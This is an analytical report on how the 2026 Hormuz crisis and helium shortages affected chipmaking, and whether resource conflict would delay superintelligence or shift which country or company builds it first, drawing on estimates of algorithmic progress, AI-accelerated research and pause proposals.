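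Governments across Asia rationed fuel and banned some exports, but the widespread power cuts many people had feared had mostly not happened after six months, according to Silver (2026), in *The Strait of Hormuz crisis threatened Asia's oil and gas lifeline*. One reason is that power companies burned more coal. Asian gas demand fell by only about 1 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to IEA figures summarised by AskFuzz. Competition for gas is harder in winter. Europe entered October with little gas in storage and had to bid against Asia for the remaining cargoes, according to The National's *World's top LNG buyer sees Qatar supply disruption persisting into winter* (2026).

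Most data centres were far from the disruption. Over 40 per cent of data-centre electricity use is in the United States, which produces its own gas. American export terminals were already close to full before the war, so foreign buyers could not buy much more American gas, even at higher prices.

### China's ban on helium exports

On 10 July, days after the fighting resumed, China temporarily banned helium exports. In *China's temporary helium export ban*, Hsiao (2026) takes the ban as a sign that the Chinese government did not expect the supply risk to pass quickly.

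China imports most of its helium, so the ban was meant to protect its own hospitals and chip plants, whereas its gallium controls were meant to put pressure on foreign buyers. The effect abroad was probably small but unhelpful. The European Union does not allow imports of Russian helium, and much of the output from Amur, on which Kornbluth's estimate relied, goes to China. The ban stopped Chinese traders from reselling any surplus to South Korea or Taiwan.

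Such hoarding can turn a manageable shortage into a serious one. If the United States had also kept its helium at home, Taiwan would have lost its old and new suppliers within five months. The United States had good reason not to do so, because American AI companies depend on chips from TSMC.

### How good a test this was

Nobody can observe how much computing the world would have built in 2026 without the war. Demand was growing fast enough to hide a small loss of output. If a helium shortage had cost TSMC 2 per cent of its output in a quarter when revenue grew by 35 per cent, growth without the shortage would have been about 38 per cent, and no outsider could have told the difference. The effect on memory is even harder to judge, because AI demand had already made memory scarce before the war, and a slight drop in output at Samsung or SK Hynix would have looked like part of the existing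 shortage.

The closure may have reduced chipmakers' output by a per cent or two, but a loss of 10 per cent would almost certainly have become public. TSMC's most advanced plants were running at capacity, so they could not have made up for idle machines. Listed companies also have to warn investors about serious problems, and GlobalFoundries was the only large chipmaker known to have quantified the damage, which it put at half a percentage point of margin.

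The shock was also partial, because two thirds of the world's helium never passed through the strait and Qatar restarted some production in the second half of the year. The episode is therefore good evidence of what happens when a third of a cheap input is lost and there are other suppliers and large stocks, but it doesn't show what would happen if an input were lost entirely or if nobody had stored it.

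Helium supply is still disrupted. If Qatar had stayed shut, Amur had delivered what Kornbluth expected and nobody had cut their use, the market would have been short by about 1.35 billion cubic feet a year. A cavern stock of 1.5 billion cubic feet would cover that for about 13 months, only four months longer than the war has lasted. The stock should last longer because many users have cut back and Qatar has partly restarted. But spot prices had roughly doubled by June and tripled by October, which suggests that the buffers are shrinking. Prices once peaked above $2,000 per thousand cubic feet before the war, and analysts quoted by 凤凰网 think they could reach that level again.

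### A longer closure, a wider war or a blockade of Taiwan

A longer closure would first force more users out of the helium market. Chipmakers could still outbid hospitals, but smaller chipmakers such as Polar might have to cut production, and suppliers might ration even the largest customers. A few more years of high prices would also bring new supply. One company, Blue Spruce Operating, plans a helium and gas plant in Wyoming.

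For oil, the danger is that the war spreads to the routes that bypass the strait. In late November the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, claimed to have hit Saudi Arabia's largest refinery, at Ras Tanura, according to Ship & Bunker's *Supply Shortage Concerns Dominate Crude Trading Following Hormuz, Saudi Strikes* (2026). BNN Bloomberg attributes part of November's fall in exports to lower flows through an important Saudi pipeline. The bank ING still expects a growing oil surplus in 2027. Silver warns that the measures that protected the market in the first half of 2026 might not work again. This warning seems better founded for gas than for oil, because LNG exporters have no pipeline around the strait and Europe's gas stores are low.

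A blockade of Taiwan's own ports would endanger the island much more than the Hormuz closure did. During the closure, Taiwan could pay more and buy helium from Texas or gas from Australia, but a blockade would keep tankers out at any price. Taiwan's LNG tanks would be empty after about 11 days, and the island would then lose over 40 per cent of its electricity. The government could cut power to homes and other factories to keep TSMC running, as the company uses roughly a tenth of the island's electricity. But even a brief interruption can ruin the wafers being processed, and the plants also need a steady supply of imported chemicals and spare parts.

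A full blockade would also stop chips from leaving Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced processors. For several years, TSMC's plants in Arizona and Japan could replace only a small part of that output. Buyers of advanced AI chips have nothing comparable to the cavern storage, recycling and second large producer that helium users could fall back on when Qatar's supply stopped.

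## Whether resource conflict would delay superintelligence or change who builds it

A blockade of Taiwan would cut off most new AI chips, but the chips already in data centres would keep running and researchers would keep finding better ways to use them. This complicates the argument that conflict would delay superintelligence by reducing the supply of metal and electricity needed for the growing compute that better AI requires. Growing compute does need materials and power, although the Hormuz closure suggests that chipmakers can lose a good part of one input with little harm. It is less clear how far progress depends on compute, and how much later superintelligence would arrive if compute grew more slowly.

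### How much progress comes from better methods

Developers can improve AI by using more training compute, better algorithms or better training data. Researchers usually measure progress in algorithms and data together, by how much less training compute is needed each year to reach the same capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold reduction a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between twofold and 50-fold. The range is wide because companies seldom disclose how much compute they use for training, and benchmarks go out of date quickly.

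Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. Gains from methods and compute multiply, so their shares of progress depend on logarithms:

methods' share = ln(methods' gain) / [ln(methods' gain) + ln(compute's gain)].

If better methods bring a tenfold gain and more computing a 4.1-fold gain, methods account for 62 per cent of progress. Across Epoch AI's range, that share varies from 33 to 73 per cent. Half is a reasonable round figure, but only if the two contributions are separate.

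### Whether better methods need more compute

Gundlach and colleagues doubt that they are. An earlier study estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. To find out why, Gundlach's team removed innovations from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. The innovations tested this way explained less than a tenfold gain.

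Two changes that help more as compute grows made up 88 per cent of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured in logarithms. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between enlarging a model and giving it more text to learn from. If future advances are similar, developers whose compute stopped growing would also lose much of the benefit of new methods. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations and the results were extrapolated to training runs 100,000 times as large.

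Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, similarly concludes that restricting hardware slows progress without halting it. Three improvements that work at any scale together cut the compute his team's small model needed by a factor of 3.5, while he estimates the transformer's benefit at 10- to 50-fold for large models. Developers may also need large experiments to notice that an idea like the transformer works. But he points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek, which export controls kept from the best chips, trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on better chips for its largest Llama 3.1 model.

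Better data may depend less on compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of the public model designs and text collections of 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. This conflicts with Gundlach and colleagues' result less than it seems, because the transformer was already in use by 2019 and small models gain little from methods that work best at scale. Preparing good data also takes compute, since developers often use a large model to write training text for a smaller one.

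### The acceleration of 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the increase (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

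This is the best evidence that progress can speed up without extra growth in compute, but the size of the speed-up is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4-fold when the data include other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's compute was still growing throughout, so the study cannot show what would happen if that growth stopped.

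OpenAI's figures also support this. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's record of pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, found that this loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

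In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation for the jump, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used compute it already had. If so, part of the jump is a delayed effect of more compute.

Loss also leaves out what models learn later in training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which later training produced nearly all of OpenAI's progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the same criticism, although he published Anthropic's own loss curve in response. The loss record is good evidence that AI is improving faster, but it does not show how much of that improvement would still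 happen if chips were scarce.

### How long a shock would delay AI

Suppose that compute doubles every nine months and that a resource shock halves its growth rate for one year. Compute would normally double 1.33 times in that year, but now it doubles only 0.67 times. The missing two thirds of a doubling is worth six months of normal growth, so every later level of compute arrives six months late. More generally,

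delay = length of the shock × fraction of growth lost × share of progress that depends on growth in compute.

If methods contribute half of progress and keep improving at the same rate, the delay in capability is 12 × 0.5 × 0.5, or three months. If developing better methods also requires compute for experiments, the shock slows that work too, and the delay could be the full six months.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled this second possibility. They measure capability by the length of software task that an AI agent completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would take. In their main model, research on methods depends only on compute for experiments, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of capability. In an appendix they add research staff:

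progress is proportional to [1 + r(1 − a)]·c + r·a·l.

Here c and l are the growth rates of compute and research labour, a is the weight of labour in research, and r, the return to research, is how strongly research effort improves methods. The estimates for OpenAI are 0.67 for a and 0.95 for r, with staff growing 1.6-fold a year. The table applies this formula to the one-year shock, assuming compute normally grows about 2.5-fold a year.

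| Assumption | Progress lost during the year | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Methods are half of progress and need no extra compute | 25% | 3 months |
| Methods depend only on compute for experiments | 50% | 6 months |
| Methods also depend on staff, growing 1.6-fold a year | 40% | 4.8 months |
| AI makes research labour grow tenfold a year | 23% | 2.7 months |

The last row is optimistic, because AI researchers run on chips too and a shortage would limit how many could work at once.

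Halving growth in computing power for a year would take a very large shock. Ignoring chips that wear out, shipments of computing power would have to fall about 61 per cent short of plan, to roughly the previous year's level. By the same arithmetic, losing 2 per cent of a year's output, near the upper end of what the Hormuz closure may have cost chipmakers, would delay growth in computing power by about five days. A year with no new chips would delay it by 12 months.

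A lasting slowdown is more serious, because the delay keeps growing. Whitfill and colleagues combined their model with OpenAI's 2025 spending plans, under which compute would grow more slowly from about 2028. Their model then projects that AI able to complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. If it has to succeed 80 per cent of the time, the delay is seven years. These projections extrapolate from progress between 2019 and 2025, but AI has since improved faster, and METR's findings at Anthropic are hard to reconcile with a strict link between compute and progress. Developers could also invest more in algorithms, which METR researchers predicted in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) would partly make up for limits on compute.

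### An intelligence explosion from software alone

Resource conflict might barely delay superintelligence if AI became able to improve itself on existing chips. In a software-only intelligence explosion, AI systems do the research that improves AI software. The same chips then run more or better AI researchers, so each improvement comes sooner than the last. Unlike the industrial explosion, this loop needs no new mines or factories.

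Whether it speeds up depends on r. If doubling all the research done so far multiplies the efficiency of the software by 2^r, and twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers, each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. With r at 2, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long, and progress accelerates. With r at 0.5, each takes twice as long, and the loop fizzles out. The dividing line is 1, and Epoch AI reports that published estimates fall on both sides of it.

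That calculation ignores experiments. If the compute for experiments stays fixed, only the labour part of research grows, and the relevant number is r × a. For OpenAI this is 0.95 × 0.67, or 0.64, which is too low for an explosion. But Epoch AI thinks the usual estimates of r are too low because they assume that methods improve only threefold a year. Nobody has measured that rate well, but if it is really tenfold and the same correction applies here, r × a roughly doubles to 1.3, which is enough for an explosion.

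Epoch AI's article still leans against a software intelligence explosion, because many past gains came from methods that needed growing compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection but thinks its effect is small. He guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, and in that time little of the measured gain can come from larger training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that methods that need growing compute can support an argument either way, depending on the rest of the model.

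Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes two main physical obstacles. Fixed compute limits how many experiments can run at once, and each new model may take months to train. Forethought expects both to slow progress but finds plausible ways around them. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the acceleration at Anthropic counts against the most extreme version of the bottleneck argument, in which extra research labour barely helps without faster growth in compute. He finds it more plausible that a shortage of compute would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, but the evidence from Anthropic does not test that.

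The timescale matters as much as the value of r. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In that case, a mineral shortage would come too late to matter, because it mainly affects chips that companies have not yet built. Only an event that switched off existing data centres, such as an attack or a long power cut, could cause much delay. If the loop fades and superintelligence is ten years away, the growth of compute over those years matters far more.

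### Why a six-week pause may cost only days

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the length of the pause (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

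The effect is small because research continues during the six weeks. Staff and existing AI systems keep improving methods, and the chips can run experiments, so training starts with better methods than if it had begun earlier.

Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model for their own research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is longer than a single wait because each generation of AI helps to build the next, but it stays modest because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

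These results are a fair guide to the effect of one shipment of chips arriving six weeks late. They are of little use for predicting the effects of a war that cuts off chips or power for a year, because such a war would reduce experiments and the number of AI researchers as well as postponing a training run.

### Who would get the scarce compute

A shortage would affect AI companies less than most other users because they can pay more, as they have for memory. Suppose that AI companies use half the world's memory chips and output falls by 10 per cent. If they keep their full supply, everyone else loses 20 per cent of theirs, and the growth of AI doesn't slow. Governments might also order suppliers to serve AI companies first if they came to see AI as a military necessity. Electricity is harder to divert in this way because politicians need the votes of households.

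Scarcity would probably also favour the largest AI companies over smaller ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that a single company may own between 10 and 40 per cent of the world's data-centre AI chips. A company that went from the bottom of that range to the top would quadruple its compute without the world total growing. At one doubling every nine months, that equals 18 months of normal growth. The leading developer could therefore keep up its pace through a long shortage by buying or renting chips from others, for as long as it could find willing suppliers. If the most valuable methods need large amounts of compute, smaller rivals would fall behind in research too.

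The need for electricity already influences where companies build data centres. In 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, on a campus planned for five gigawatts. The Gulf has cheap energy and governments that can approve projects quickly, but less than a year after the announcement it was at the centre of a war. A country that hosts many data centres gains influence over who uses them, and the companies that build there take on its military risks.

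States are also taking stakes in mines. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the Mountain Pass rare-earth mine, and guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years. A deal like this can keep a mine open when prices fall and give the state first claim on its output in a crisis. It does little for a race that ends in two years, because refineries and magnet plants take about that long or longer to build.

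A resource shortage could change which country builds superintelligence first if it delays the leader more than its rivals. For example, a six-month delay would erase a six-month lead if it affected only the leader, but not if it affected both countries equally.

A blockade of Taiwan could be such a case. American companies rely on TSMC for their best processors, while American export controls have already pushed China towards making its own. The United States would keep a large advantage in installed chips for a while. If it had five times China's compute and added none, while China's compute doubled every year, China would catch up in about 2.3 years. So a blockade would help China little if superintelligence were a year away, but it could determine who builds it first if superintelligence were five years away. This assumes that China could keep making chips during the blockade, which would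 be doubtful if the United States and its allies responded by cutting off equipment and materials.

### How rivalry could speed up the race

Conflict may also lead governments to spend more. A state that fears losing access to chips has reason to pay for stockpiles, power stations and factories that private investors would consider too risky. Suppose that a shock sets compute growth back six months in its first year, and that emergency spending then makes compute grow 25 per cent faster than before, doubling every 7.2 months instead of every nine. Each month of faster growth then makes up a quarter of a month of the delay. After two more years, compute reaches the level it would have reached without the conflict, and anything that would have arrived after that point arrives sooner.

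The 25 per cent figure is only an illustration, and extra spending cannot quickly provide turbines or lithography machines that have not been built. Still, the example shows how a resource war could delay systems that were two years away but bring forward those that were six years away, so it need not delay superintelligence overall.

Rivalry also makes it harder to slow down for safety. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July 2026 by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, warns that competitive pressure discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers must improve their models more slowly, but also that failing to build AI could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers. A government that had just lost a mineral supply to a rival would probably find the second argument more persuasive.

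### Whether scarcity could favour a slowdown

Resource conflict could also lead to an agreement to slow down. The October 2025 truce between the United States and China suggests that threats to each other's supplies can lead to bargaining. A chip shortage also makes a slowdown easier to accept, because a government gives up less by agreeing not to add computing capacity that it could not have added anyway. The chokepoints that cause disputes could help enforce a deal, since inspectors can count advanced chips and find gigawatt data centres far more easily than they can monitor ideas.

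Some researchers want a much longer delay than any shortage is likely to cause. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He favours capping the compute that companies use for AI research, which would address a weakness of limiting training runs alone. If methods improve tenfold a year, after three years a developer needs only a thousandth as much compute to train a model of the same ability. Forethought's notes on scale-dependent methods add that limiting better algorithms without also limiting compute would probably fail.

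So far there is only weak evidence that scarcity leads to restraint. The truce of 2025 restored the flow of minerals but did nothing to limit AI. A country that expected to gain from a shortage would have little reason to sign a deal that froze its progress, and one that felt cut off might suspect its rival of cheating. The proposals of late 2026 for shared limits came from companies whose compute was still growing fast. Pachocki and Kaplan both want developers to agree on common measures of progress because they are unsure that they can control what they are building, and they would have that concern even if supplies were never interrupted.
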